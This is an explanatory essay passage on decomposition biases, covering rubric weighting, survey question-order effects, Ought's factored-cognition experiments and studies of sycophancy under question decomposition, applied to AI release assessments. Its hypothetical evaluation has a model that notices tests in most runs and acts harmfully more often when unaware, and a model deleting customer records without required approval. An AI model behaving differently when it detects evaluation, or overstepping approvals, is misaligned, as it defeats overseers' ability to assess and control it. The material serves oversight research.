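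The order in which people assign weights can reverse part of the effect. In flat weighting, they weight all the bottom items at once, and an objective's weight is the sum of its items' weights. In hierarchical weighting, they divide the weight among the main objectives, then divide each objective's share among its items. If a tree has one item for usefulness, one for risk and four for cost, someone who always gives equal weights would give cost four sixths (67%) in flat weighting but only a third in hierarchical weighting, where each cost item would get 8%. An objective with many items therefore gets more total weight in flat weighting, but in hierarchical weighting each of its items gets less weight than the items of less divided objectives.

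In practice, people's weights fall somewhere between equal weights and their own preferences. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, Jacobi and Hobbs had electric utility employees weight environmental and economic effects by both methods. The weights fitted a model in which people start with equal shares within each branch and adjust too little.

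To see whether such effects occur outside experiments, Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, compared the trees and weights from 61 environmental and energy decisions. They found that a tree's structure can substantially influence the weights, and that hierarchical weighting seems sensitive to branches with unequal numbers of items. They found no evidence that people simply weight everything equally. Because these were real decisions, the analysts may have had good reasons to draw more branches for some objectives, so it is hard to tell how much of the pattern the trees caused.

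### Rubrics

A rubric is much like a value tree, with criteria as the items at the bottom. The score is usually a weighted share of the criteria met, so if the weights are equal, a part's influence depends on how many criteria it has.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together. Response X correctly warns of an interaction but is curt and badly organised. Response Y is polite and clear, and it misses the interaction. Two rubrics both reward accuracy and presentation:

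| | Rubric 1 | Rubric 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct about the interaction | Names the interaction; says how serious it is; says what to do |
| Presentation | Clear; well organised; polite | Clear, well organised and polite |
| Score of X | 1 of 4, or 25% | 3 of 4, or 75% |
| Score of Y | 3 of 4, or 75% | 1 of 4, or 25% |

A judge could apply both rubrics correctly and still prefer one response under the first and the other under the second. This reversal doesn't involve support theory or partition dependence, so a judge with no human biases would also show it. In the error formula, the whole difference between the rubrics is a decomposition effect.

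If a developer trains a model on rubric 1, the model can earn three quarters of the available reward without learning anything about medicines. The developer may think accuracy matters most and not notice that presentation earns three times as much reward. Developers can easily create this kind of imbalance by accident, because it's simpler to write many short criteria about format and tone than about whether an argument is sound.

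Finer criteria do have the advantage of allowing partial credit. Under rubric 2, a response that names the interaction but misjudges how serious it is gets some credit for accuracy, while under rubric 1 the grader has to mark it right or wrong. But this only helps if a model can pass some of the accuracy criteria and fail others. If it always passes or fails all three together, they amount to one criterion counted three times.

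A developer can keep the detail without the extra weight by deciding how much each part is worth before splitting it. If accuracy is worth 60% of the score, each of its three criteria gets 20%, and splitting one of them again would give each half 10%. Both rubrics above would then give X 60% and Y 40%. The choice of 60% still matters, and the research on value trees suggests people may choose a different figure if they have already seen the criteria.

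Language models that write rubrics also decide how finely to divide each part, and as with search queries, the number of items they produce may have little to do with what the question needs. If all criteria have equal weight, each accounts for 20% of the score on a list of five, a typical length for the human-written lists in RubricBench, and about 8% on a list of 13, the average for one of the automatic methods. A criterion about when to refuse a dangerous request could appear on both lists but have less than half as much influence on the longer one.

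RubricBench can't show how much this matters, because its human and model-written lists differed in content as well as length. A cleaner experiment would split one criterion into several, keep its meaning and all the other criteria the same, and count how often the preferred response changes. Running it once with equal weights and once with fixed weights for each part would help separate the arithmetic from any effect on the judge. A judge model that reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score has no explicit weights to inspect, and it could give extra importance to the most detailed part, as people do.

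## The order in which subquestions are asked

Two decomposers can agree on every subquestion and still get different answers, because one asks about test awareness first and the other asks about it last. An order effect is a change in an answer caused by which questions came before it. An earlier question can change a later answer in at least four ways:

- It brings material to mind. Smith (1982), in *Conditional Order Effects*, notes that people report more crimes against themselves after questions about their attitudes to crime. They may be searching their memories harder, misdating old incidents or exaggerating.
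- It sets a standard of comparison. In January 1995, 20% of Americans told CBS News they had a favourable opinion of Senator Bob Dole, just after questions about President Clinton. A month later, 40% did, this time after a question about Pat Buchanan, whom only 10% viewed favourably. Frankovic, in *Why Question Order Changes Poll Results*, puts the jump down to the comparison, though these were separate polls and some opinions may really have changed.
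- It creates pressure to be consistent. Someone who has just claimed a right for their own side finds it harder to deny it to the other.
- It leads people to leave out what they have already said. If a friend asks "How is your wife?" and then "And how is your family?", the second question probably means the children.

Psychologists speak of assimilation when the later answer moves towards the earlier one, and of contrast when it moves away.

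### American and Communist reporters

The best-known case of pressure to be consistent comes from a 1948 poll. When pollsters asked Americans whether the United States should admit Communist news reporters, 37% said yes. Other respondents were first asked whether a Communist country like Russia should admit American reporters, and 73% of them then said the United States should admit Communist reporters. Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, attribute this to a norm of even-handedness, which the first question activates.

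A 1980 replication found a smaller effect. The 1980 percentages below are calculated from Smith's counts, with two column headings swapped because the printed ones contradict the paper's text.

| | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Admit Communist reporters, 1948 | 37% | 73% |
| Admit Russian reporters, 1980 | 57% | 76% |
| Admit American reporters to Russia, 1980 | 83% | 66% |

The effect runs in both directions. People who start with the Russians become less willing to demand access for Americans.

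Smith also found that the effect depended on how people answered the first question, not just on being asked it. Among those who would keep Russian reporters out, 22% wanted American reporters admitted to Russia when the Russian question came first, compared with 40% when the American question came first. Among those who would let Russian reporters in, nearly everyone supported admitting the Americans in either order. The comparison is imperfect because the order also changed who ended up in each group. Still, it suggests that an answerer who gets one subquestion wrong may adjust the next answer to match.

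Even-handedness can only produce an order effect if people would otherwise treat the two sides differently. Stark and colleagues tested this with a pair of questions from 1947 on whether businesses and labour unions should be allowed to contribute to political campaigns. In the original survey, support for business contributions was 13% when that question came first and 24% when it came second. Between 2013 and 2015, asking it second raised support by only about four to six percentage points in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, where people favoured unions over businesses, as the explanation requires. In Germany, Norway and Sweden, where they did not, the order made no significant difference.

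Many pairs of related questions show no order effect. In *Question order effects*, Höhne and Goerres (2023) asked 874 members of a German online panel about political solidarity with Germany and with Europe, and the order of the questions did not change the answers.

### Dating and happiness

Often one subquestion is about a part and another is about the whole. *The Context Paradox in Attitude Surveys* (Strack, Martin and Schwarz, 1987) describes a study of such a pair with 180 students at the University of Illinois. The students rated how happy they were with their dating and with life in general. Another 180 reported how many dates they had in a month instead of how happy they were with their dating. The table shows the correlation between the dating answer and general happiness.

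| Order and presentation | Happiness with dating | Number of dates |
|---|---|---|
| Life in general first | 0.16 | −0.12 |
| Dating first, at the end of the previous page | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Dating first, with both introduced as a pair | 0.26 | 0.15 |

Students who had just thought about dating drew on those thoughts when asked about life in general, an effect called part-whole assimilation. The introduction in the last row told students that the researchers wanted to learn about "two areas of life". Strack and colleagues argue that this led students to treat the two questions as part of one conversation and, because people try not to repeat themselves in conversation, to take "life in general" to mean everything apart from dating.

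The average ratings hardly changed, so comparing them would not have revealed an order effect, even though the number of dates went from explaining about 1% of the variation in general happiness to explaining 44%. Smith describes a similar case in which effects in opposite directions partly cancelled out. After a series of gloomy statements about society, confidence in major companies fell from 33% to 10% among people who agreed with half the statements, but rose from 40% to 51% among those who agreed with none.

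Assimilation can lead an overseer to count one part twice. If a decomposer asks about a model's cyber skills and then about its overall danger, the second answer may mostly repeat the first. Averaging the two would then give cyber skills far more weight than the list of subquestions suggests.

The published version, *Priming and communication*, appeared in 1988 and became a standard reference, but its correlations come from groups of about 60 students. Schimmack and Oishi's *The influence of chronically and temporarily accessible information on life satisfaction judgments* (2005) pooled experiments of this kind and found that item order usually had only a small effect. Surveys about marriage have found effects in opposite directions. In one that Strack and colleagues cite, 52% of married people called themselves very happy when the general question came first, and 38% when it followed a question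 about their marriage. Smith's figures for the 1980 General Social Survey work out at 34% and 42% respectively. Strack and colleagues would attribute the difference to whether respondents thought the two questions belonged together. The dating experiments make that plausible, but nobody knows whether the married respondents saw the questions that way.

In another experiment, Strack and colleagues asked 40 students in Mannheim how happy and how satisfied they were with their lives. The two answers had a correlation of 0.91 when the questions simply followed each other and 0.59 when an introduction described them as two aspects of well-being. The students seem to have looked for a difference because the introduction implied that there was one. An answerer who receives two near-identical subquestions under one heading may do the same, and an overseer who asked both as a check could then mistake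 the disagreement for real uncertainty.

### An effect with the wrong explanation

Subtraction, in which people leave out the part they have already covered, may not explain every fall in a general answer. Research on abortion surveys gives an example. In 1979, 61% of Americans said that a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion when that question came first. The figure was 48% when it followed a question about abortion when there is a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. Support in the case of a defect was about the same in either order.

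According to the subtraction account, respondents who get the general question first count possible defects among the woman's reasons, while those who have already answered a question about defects do not. But Smith shows that support fell by 13 points both among people who accepted abortion for a defect and among people who rejected it. Those who rejected it had no favourable reason to subtract. Perhaps the first question made the second reason look weak by comparison. Smith also suggests that the first question redefined the second, so that people no longer imagined special circumstances.

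Stark and colleagues found the effect in 12 of 14 samples from 12 countries, with drops of up to 21 points in Germany. It even appeared in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, where people did not see the two reasons as different enough for subtraction or contrast to work. So the effect is fairly dependable, but its cause is still unclear, and a decomposer can't correct for it by telling answerers to include everything they have already mentioned.

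### Four patterns and one regularity

Moore (2002), in *Measuring New Types of Question-Order Effects*, classified order effects by how the answers to both questions change, using examples from Gallup polls of the 1990s. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, give the figures for respondents who answered yes or no.

| Type | Question | Yes when first | Yes when second |
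|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: the answers move together | Is Bill Clinton honest? | 53% | 59% |
| | Is Al Gore honest? | 76% | 67% |
| Contrast: the answers move apart | Is Newt Gingrich honest? | 48% | 41% |
| | Is Bob Dole honest? | 69% | 71% |
| Additive: both rise | Do many white people dislike black people? | 42% | 54% |
| | Do many black people dislike white people? | 46% | 56% |
| Subtractive: both fall | Should Pete Rose be eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame? | 66% | 54% |
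| | Should Joe Jackson be eligible? | 48% | 36% |

The four types have little in common on the surface, but most of the data obey one equation. Call the questions A and B, and write y for yes and n for no. The QQ equality (for "quantum question") is:

```
P(Ay, then By) + P(An, then Bn) = P(By, then Ay) + P(Bn, then An)
```

The share of people who answer both questions yes or both no is therefore the same in either order. Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, tested this on about 70 national surveys, each with 651 to 3,006 participants, and found strong support. Smith's counts for the 1980 reporters experiment also fit.

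| Questions | Asked first | Yes to both | No to both | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton and Gore | Clinton | 49.0% | 28.9% | 77.9% |
| | Gore | 56.3% | 21.3% | 77.6% |
| Russian and American reporters | Russian | 56.9% | 33.3% | 90.2% |
| | American | 73.5% | 14.1% | 87.6% |
| Rose and Jackson | Rose | 33.8% | 32.0% | 65.8% |
| | Jackson | 41.6% | 39.4% | 81.0% |

The gap of 2.6 points for the reporters could easily be due to chance. If reversing the order increases the number of people who say yes to both questions, the equality requires an equal decrease in the number who say no to both. It doesn't limit how much either answer can change.

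The order of subquestions can change the result when their answers are combined. If the two reporter questions were safety checks and release required a yes to both, changing their order would raise the approval rate from 57% to 74%. But an overseer who tracked only how often the checks disagreed would see about 10% in one order and 12% in the other, and would conclude that order hardly mattered.

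The baseball questions break the equality by 15 points. Wang and Busemeyer had reason to expect this, because their derivation assumes that only the preceding question changes the context, and in this poll the interviewer also explained before each question what the player had done wrong. Most subquestions in a decomposition come with background too, so an overseer shouldn't count on the equality holding for them.

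### Is judgment quantum?

Wang and Busemeyer derived the equality from the mathematics of quantum theory before testing it. In their model, an opinion is an arrow of length 1. Each question has two perpendicular axes, one for yes and one for no, and the probability of a yes is the squared length of the arrow's shadow on the yes axis. Giving an answer turns the arrow onto the chosen axis, which changes the probabilities for the next question. In their illustration, 70% would call Clinton honest and 96% would call Gore honest if asked about him first. The two yes axes are 45 degrees apart, so 50% would call either man honest if asked about him second. The equality holds for any angle because the angle between the axes is the same whichever question comes first. The model deserves to be taken seriously because it predicts the equality without any adjustable number. Wang and Busemeyer add that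 standard models built on ordinary probability don't generally predict it.

But some ordinary models do. *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* answers the challenge with models in which people may repeat a choice. A very simple version shows how this can work. Suppose a share r of people just give their first answer again, and everyone else answers both questions from fixed opinions, which match in a share m of cases. Then:

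```
share of matching answers = r + (1 − r) × m
```

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the order, so the equality holds without any quantum mathematics. With r at 0.7, this version predicts that, when asked second, 75% would admit Russian reporters and 65% would want American ones admitted. The actual figures were 76% and 66%. This version can't produce a contrast effect, so it doesn't explain everything, but it shows that the equality alone doesn't prove quantum judgment.

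Other objections concern the quantum model itself. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) challenges the explanation for why the baseball data violate the equality. If the background counts as part of each question, nothing comes between the two questions, and the equality should hold. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* argues that the conventional theory must be modified to account for both order effects and other basic properties of people's responses. *Quantum-like cognition and decision making in the light of quantum measurement theory* (2025) discusses one such difficulty. People tend to repeat their answer when a question is asked again, but in the arrow model an intervening question should sometimes change it.

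Broader quantum models exist, but they lose some of the original model's appeal. *Quantum-like modeling of the order effect in decision making* (Lebedev and Khrennikov, 2018) shows that a wider class of quantum measurements can violate the equality. Data that violate it would therefore rule out the simple model but not quantum models in general.

*Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* still treats the equality as evidence for quantum-like structure and holds that order effects are "not biases to be corrected away". Even if that is right about the mind, an overseer who gets two verdicts on the same model from different question orders has to decide which one to act on.

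### Answers in sequence and answers kept apart

In all these experiments, one person answers both questions. If each subquestion goes to a separate answerer who sees no earlier answers, as in the usual design for factored cognition, order can't affect the answerers. It can still affect the result through the decomposer or when the answers are recombined.

In amplification, the human expert reads each subanswer before thinking of the next subquestion, so an early answer influences later subquestions, which may quote it. A decomposer who writes all the subquestions in advance avoids this problem.

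A person who combines subanswers by reading them one after another may reach a different conclusion if the order changes, whereas a formula that adds or counts them gives the same total in any order. After reading about a serious failure, the person could find a minor one either more sinister or hardly worth mentioning, and the survey research gives no simple rule for predicting which.

### Language models

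A language model that answers several subquestions in one conversation is in the same position as the survey respondent, because everything earlier in the conversation, including its own answers, is part of the input for its next answer.

Early work studied the order of premises within a single question. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) tested models on logic problems with the same premises in different orders. Accuracy was highest when the premises appeared in the order a proof would use them, and rearranging them could lower it by more than 30%, even though the order doesn't affect which conclusion follows. The models probably had difficulty going back to a premise they had already passed, which is a different problem from a tendency to keep answers consistent or avoid repetition.

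*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tests something closer to decomposition. The researchers cut complete instructions into pieces and revealed them one at a time. Across six kinds of task, the models' average performance was 39% lower than with the full instruction in one message. Putting all the pieces into a single message removed most of the loss, so most of it came from revealing them one at a time. The models tended to attempt an answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and keep relying on that attempt even when later pieces contradicted it.

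This resembles the pressure to be consistent, although a model may keep an early answer only because the text is still in its context. It also suggests that the first few subquestions in a conversation matter most. But the experiment compared giving information gradually with giving it all at once and did not swap the order of two subquestions, and both studies used models that developers have since replaced. A more direct test would give a current model the same two subquestions in both orders, once in a shared conversation and once in separate ones. If the order made a difference only in the shared conversation, the earlier question or answer would have to be the cause.

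### The release question in two orders

The order of subquestions could produce the two splits of the release assessment even if every answerer worked alone. This could happen if the decomposer reads each subanswer before writing the next subquestion and stops when nothing looks wrong.

In split A, the decomposer first asks, "How often did the model act harmfully in the tests?" The answer is 3.1%, which is below the 5% limit, so the decomposer moves on to skills and safeguards, gets two passes and releases the model. In split B, the decomposer first asks, "Could the model tell that it was in a test?" The model showed signs of this in 700 of 1,000 runs, so the decomposer then asks about the other 300, where the rate of harmful behavior is 8%, and does not release the model. Both decomposers were willing to follow up a worrying answer, but only the one in split B got such an answer early enough.

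Suppose a single answerer handles two subquestions in sequence. The specific one is "How often did the model act harmfully when it showed no signs of noticing a test?" The general one is "How often does this model act harmfully?" The survey research suggests three ways to understand the general question.

| Order and presentation | What the answerer takes the general question to cover | Answer | Verdict |
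|---|---|---|---|
| General question first | All 1,000 runs | 3.1% | release |
| Specific question first, apparently unrelated | Mainly the 300 runs they have just examined | up to 8% | do not release |
| Specific question first, introduced as a pair | The 700 runs they have not yet reported on | 1% | release |

The last row is the most worrying. The answerer has already reported the 8% and leaves it out of the general answer to avoid repetition, so a recombination rule that uses only the general answer will omit the most important finding.

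A more precise question would prevent this mistake. The answer to "In what share of all 1,000 runs did the model act harmfully?" is 3.1% whatever the order of the subquestions. Precision would not help with a question such as "Are these tests a good guide to ordinary use?", which can't be answered by counting. An answerer may well judge that question differently after reading 3.1% than after reading 8%.

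## Answering subquestions without sight of the whole

Isolating answerers, so that each sees only one subquestion and the material supplied with it, helps guard against order effects and wishful answers. An answerer who hasn't seen the other subquestions can't adjust an answer to match them, and one who doesn't know the main question can't lean towards the verdict the decomposer wants. But an isolated answerer also misses facts that should change the answer, unless the decomposer chooses to pass them on.

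Suppose an answerer in the release assessment has to say whether the model acted harmfully in one test run. The log shows the model deleting a customer's records. The decomposer could add any of these facts:

| Added context | What it does to the answer |
|---|---|
| The customer had asked for the deletion | The action now looks harmless |
| Company rules required a manager's approval, which the model never got | The action looks harmful again |
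| The developer hopes to release the model on Monday | Nothing, if the answerer can ignore it |

Isolating a subquestion hides the release date from the person answering it, as it should, but also hides the customer's request and the company's rules. If the decomposer passes on only the request, that person will honestly answer "not harmful". Among the runs where the model showed no signs of noticing a test, 24 were harmful. If ten of those were marked "not harmful" for this reason, the harmful rate for that group would fall from 8% to 4.7%, just below the developer's limit.

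### Ten minutes per programmer

In Ought's relay experiment, which ran from September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that require working code. Each player had ten minutes on a problem before handing the shared notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. One player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes per problem.

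The players started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. Many problems therefore got no more time than a single person might have needed.

The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because one line of code set the first digit of a number incorrectly. The bug was still there when the last player finished. The players had nearly seven hours in total, but each had at most ten minutes to find the wrong line in a large and complicated program.

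One player later described opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step and needing the whole turn to read them. The player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that didn't require understanding the full problem. Factored cognition is supposed to work this way, but it also gives whoever writes the next step a lot of influence over later players. Players also started marking which parts of their notes later players should read and which they could ignore, and with ten minutes left to work, most people would have to trust those marks.

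The researchers had not rigorously compared the relay with people working alone, and they thought players might improve with practice. Their main conclusion was that a relay of inexperienced players is *probably* less efficient on problems like these. The project's leader later said that the choice of problems, the teams or the software could all have been to blame, and that little could be concluded about the larger scientific question. The players could also see the whole problem if they had time to read it, so the experiment is better evidence about short turns than about isolation.

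### Judging film reviews one step at a time

In 2020, Ought published a more direct test. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that they judged true or false with at least 90% confidence, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then built an argument for the claim, even if it was false. The full version of the argument was a small tree, with the claim at the top, subclaims supporting it, and short quotes from the review supporting each subclaim. A different expert added rebuttals, which also had to be quotes.

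In 25 of the 49 trees in the main analysis, the expert argued for a false claim and was in effect a decomposer trying to mislead the answerers.

Each judge saw one step of a tree, without the review or the other steps. Some judged how likely a subclaim was to be true given its quotes, and others judged how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. At least four people judged each step, and Ought combined their estimates by taking a chosen percentile. Under its weakest-link rule, Ought accepted the claim only if every step scored above a threshold.

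There were also two simpler versions, one with only the claim (depth 0) and one with the claim and quotes but no subclaims (depth 1).

| | Claim only (depth 0) | With quotes (depth 1) | With subclaims and quotes (depth 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The counts for the simpler versions apparently include two reviews that the main analysis left out. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51, so 0.55 is close to no skill. When people had to guess without any evidence whether a claim was true, they were right about only 20 of 51.

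The 0.69 accuracy is less impressive because Ought chose the percentile and threshold for each depth after seeing the data. At depth 2, it used the 1st percentile of the estimates for each step and a threshold of 23%, so one sceptical judge could often cause a whole argument to be rejected. With the median estimate and a threshold of 75%, accuracy fell to 0.55. The results also don't show whether depth 2 was better than depth 1, and some depth-2 judges had more text to read.

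To study the judges' mistakes, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, which let through nine false claims instead of one. In eight of the nine, the judges had not noticed that key evidence was missing.

One of the false claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics, described its politically charged reception and was excited that the film was spreading. None of them linked the excitement to the politics, and the reviewer was in fact excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges could have noticed this gap without reading the review, but they missed it, much as people miss absent branches in a fault tree. The expert who wrote the rebuttals couldn't simply point it out, because no quote from the review stated the flaw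 in the argument.

### When the quotes point the wrong way

In other cases, the judges couldn't have found the mistake from the text they had. One claim, slightly simplified, was that "the film features a group of high-school activists". It rested on two quotes, "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". Someone reading only those quotes could reasonably picture teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults in their twenties, which is fairly clear from the rest of the review, where the reviewer mentions, for instance, that one of them is a college graduate.

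Ought describes the general pattern with conditional probabilities. If S is the claim, q the quote and t the full text of the review, then:

```
P(S | q)    > 0.6     judging from the quote alone
P(S | q, t) < 0.1     judging from the quote and the whole review
```

The odds on the claim go from better than 3 to 2 in favour to worse than 9 to 1 against. The rest of the review, which the judge does not see, therefore shifts the odds by a factor of at least 13.5.

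A judge who answers "60%" here has made no mistake, so adding judges wouldn't help. If a thousand careful people read only the quote, their average answer would be close to P(S | q), which is the wrong number. In the error formula, averaging their answers would nearly eliminate the answerers' error but leave the remaining error unchanged.

The rebuttals were supposed to supply the missing context, but each was limited to about 200 characters, while a review might run to 5,000. Sometimes 300 characters would have been enough. In other cases, the relevant details were scattered throughout the review, and no short quote could include them all.

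Judges could have protected themselves a little by considering where the quotes came from. If an expert looked through a whole review for evidence of high-school activists and found nothing better than "kids" and "brats", the film probably isn't about high-school activists. But the judges don't seem to have been suspicious enough, since for most steps their average estimate was above 50% even when the claim was false.

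Isolation also made some true claims look unsupported. At the same setting, the judges rejected 12 true claims, and the evidence for six of them was indirect or ambiguous. One review praised a film through a long paragraph about a decent woman who puts up with one rude or indifferent person after another until she snaps. The paragraph as a whole is clearly positive, but no single sentence in it reveals much about the film's quality.

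The experiment can't show how much accuracy the judges lost through isolation, because no comparable group read the full reviews. Ought's staff wrote the claims, knew the purpose of the experiment and had instructions to pick claims that suited depth-2 trees. Some of the "false" claims may not have been false, which could explain three of the nine mistakes.

Some participants judged several steps of the same tree, which Ought calls "information contamination". Ought tried to avoid this and excluded judgments from people who reported it. That makes sense in a test of isolation, but in a real assessment, the information carried over from another step might be useful context, such as the sentence about the college graduate.

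### Wentworth's objection and the replies

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the relay's failure was predictable, because people in ordinary companies are already bad at splitting up intellectual work. He says his argument is deliberately one-sided. In one of his examples, a business owner asks a lawyer to draft a contract. The owner doesn't know the law and the lawyer doesn't know exactly what the owner wants, so Wentworth expects an owner who is also a legal expert to write a better contract than the two of them together. People haven't found a general solution to the problem of dividing such work, despite centuries of practice and plenty of money.

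An engineer who agreed with Wentworth said that on their teams, the best fix for a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, so people needed to understand much of each other's work. If the laser specialist sees only a subquestion about the laser, that fix may never come up.

Researchers who are more hopeful about decomposition have replied that AI systems differ from companies in important ways:

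- Employees have their own interests, while copies of one model could all be trying to answer the question. Economic theories of why organisations are inefficient mostly depend on people wanting different things.
- Developers can work out a good procedure once and give it to every copy, whereas each employee has to learn it. The relay players might have done much better if they had agreed on a procedure in advance.
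- A model can call on far more copies of itself than any company has staff, which may make new strategies possible.

Wentworth accepts the point about procedures but thinks supporters should then be testing such procedures on people. He is less convinced about shared interests, since he has seen plenty of coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing. He also doubts that size will help, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

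The relay doesn't settle this disagreement. Before anyone played, one of the more hopeful researchers had also predicted that ten-minute turns would be far too short for harder problems, and would have been more optimistic about 30-minute turns.

The replies leave out the most important difficulty for the question of bias, which is that judges can lack the evidence they need. Better motives or a thousand identical copies would not have given the judges of the high-school claim any evidence beyond its two quotes. A better procedure could help, but only if it got the right parts of the review to the right judge, and someone would still have to choose those parts.

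### What separate contexts did for a 2023 model

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether answering subquestions in isolation protects language models from a user's opinion, in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to a relative of Claude 1.3, a model Anthropic has long since replaced. In one condition, the user said they thought a wrong answer was correct.

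The researchers compared five methods. In the first two, the model answered directly, either with or without worked examples. In the third, it reasoned step by step before answering. In the fourth, it wrote subquestions and answered them all in one context, meaning the text available to the model when it answers. In the fifth, factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion in a separate context and then used the subanswers to answer the main question. The table omits direct answers without examples, which were the least accurate.

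| Method | Accuracy without a suggestion | Drop after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer with examples | 79.7% | 16.6 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 9.2 points |

Splitting the question did not by itself protect against a wrong suggestion. When everything was in one context, the model that wrote subquestions followed the suggestion more often than the one that reasoned step by step. Answering the subquestions in separate contexts cut the drop in accuracy to less than a third of that, but lowered accuracy by about four points when there was no suggestion. Subtracting the drops from the accuracies gives about 73% for separate contexts after a wrong suggestion and 65% for step-by-step reasoning, so on these questions isolation was the better choice if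 users were often wrong.

The prompt templates show, however, that the model received the user's original question both when it wrote the subquestions and when it combined the subanswers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues added the wrong suggestion to the user's message, so the model almost certainly saw it both times. The answerers didn't see it unless the decomposer copied it into a subquestion. The remaining drop of 9.2 points probably came from a biased choice of subquestions, a biased reading of the subanswers, or both. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it never showed the suggestion at just one of the two stages.

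The instructions for the final step may have reduced bias in how the model combined the subanswers. They described the subquestions and subanswers as carefully selected and directed the model to "defer to them on all matters". That makes it harder for the model to ignore a subanswer that conflicts with the answer it would otherwise give, but the model would defer just as much to a lopsided list of subquestions.

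When the researchers put a mistake into one step, the final answer changed for 33.6% of questions when subquestions were answered in separate contexts, compared with 9.6% for step-by-step reasoning. They count this in favour of decomposition because it suggests that the written steps actually determine the answer. That dependence also gives whoever chooses the steps more influence over the answer.

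### When losing context looks like an improvement

In another test, users described themselves and then asked a question on which someone like them might have a known opinion. A model that ignored the user's views should have disagreed with the user about half the time. The model disagreed in only 4.7% of its answers when it reasoned step by step, and in 14.7% when it answered subquestions in separate contexts.

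Radhakrishnan and colleagues doubt that this result is another success for isolation. They think the decomposer probably included too little about the user for the answerers to work out what that user believed, which may be why the model flattered users less. Leaving out such details helped in this test, but it would do harm if the user had mentioned, for example, an allergy.

Elsewhere in the study, the decomposer also sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without more context, then asked them again instead of fixing them. It did this despite instructions never to refer to "the teacher" or "the father" without explaining who that was, and to quote whole passages if necessary. But a decomposer that quotes the user's message in full also passes on any opinions in it.

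Some questions avoid this problem because their parts are independent. One example from Radhakrishnan and colleagues is whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. The model's subquestions were what kind of animal Scooby-Doo is, how big a Great Dane is and how big a kangaroo's pouch is. An answerer can give the size of a pouch without knowing the original question.

The decomposer's framing carried through to the answer when the question was "When should you watch out for vampires?" One answer option was that you shouldn't, because vampires aren't real. The decomposer asked what "common folklore and mythology" says about whether vampires exist, when they are active and whether the moon affects them. The answerer said they don't exist, are active at night and respond to the moon. The decomposer included all three answers in a last subquestion but still asked when to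 watch out for vampires, and the reply was "During a new moon". The final answer was to watch out for them in dark places.

### Isolation and newer models

A 2026 experiment gives a better idea of how much isolation hurts the performance of more recent models. Madhwal and colleagues tested nine models on 1,433 factual questions that take several steps, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The researchers supplied the subquestions, which they had checked by hand.

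Each model answered the questions directly, then with all the subquestions in one context, then with a separate call for each subquestion. Each separate call left out the main question and all other steps, except for earlier answers inserted into the subquestion. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with answering directly, averaged over six sets of questions.

| Model | All subquestions in one context | Each subquestion in isolation |
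|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +10.1 points | +5.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +10.7 | +14.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +11.5 | +11.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +11.0 | +12.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.0 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.6 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.3 | −3.7 |

Answering each subquestion in a separate context, rather than all of them in one, made little consistent difference to the weaker models, which benefited from a ready-made plan either way. It lowered the accuracy of the three strongest models in 16 of their 18 results, and GPT-5.1 lost more than eight points on one set of questions.

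The decomposer can't have caused the errors, because the plans were sound. Perhaps the main question helps a model work out which of several people with the same name a subquestion refers to, or notice that an earlier answer can't be right. A model that sees only the subquestion would accept the wrong name and look up the wrong person's birthplace. However, the shared-context prompts also included worked examples, which could account for some of the difference.

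These figures measure only the drawbacks of isolation, since nobody in the experiment pushed the models towards a wrong answer. The 2023 experiment also measured a benefit, but in a much weaker model, an early relative of Claude. Newer models may need less protection from a user's opinion, in which case isolation would be a worse trade-off for them than it was for that model. But the research on loaded wording suggests that they still need some.

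### How lead agents brief their subagents

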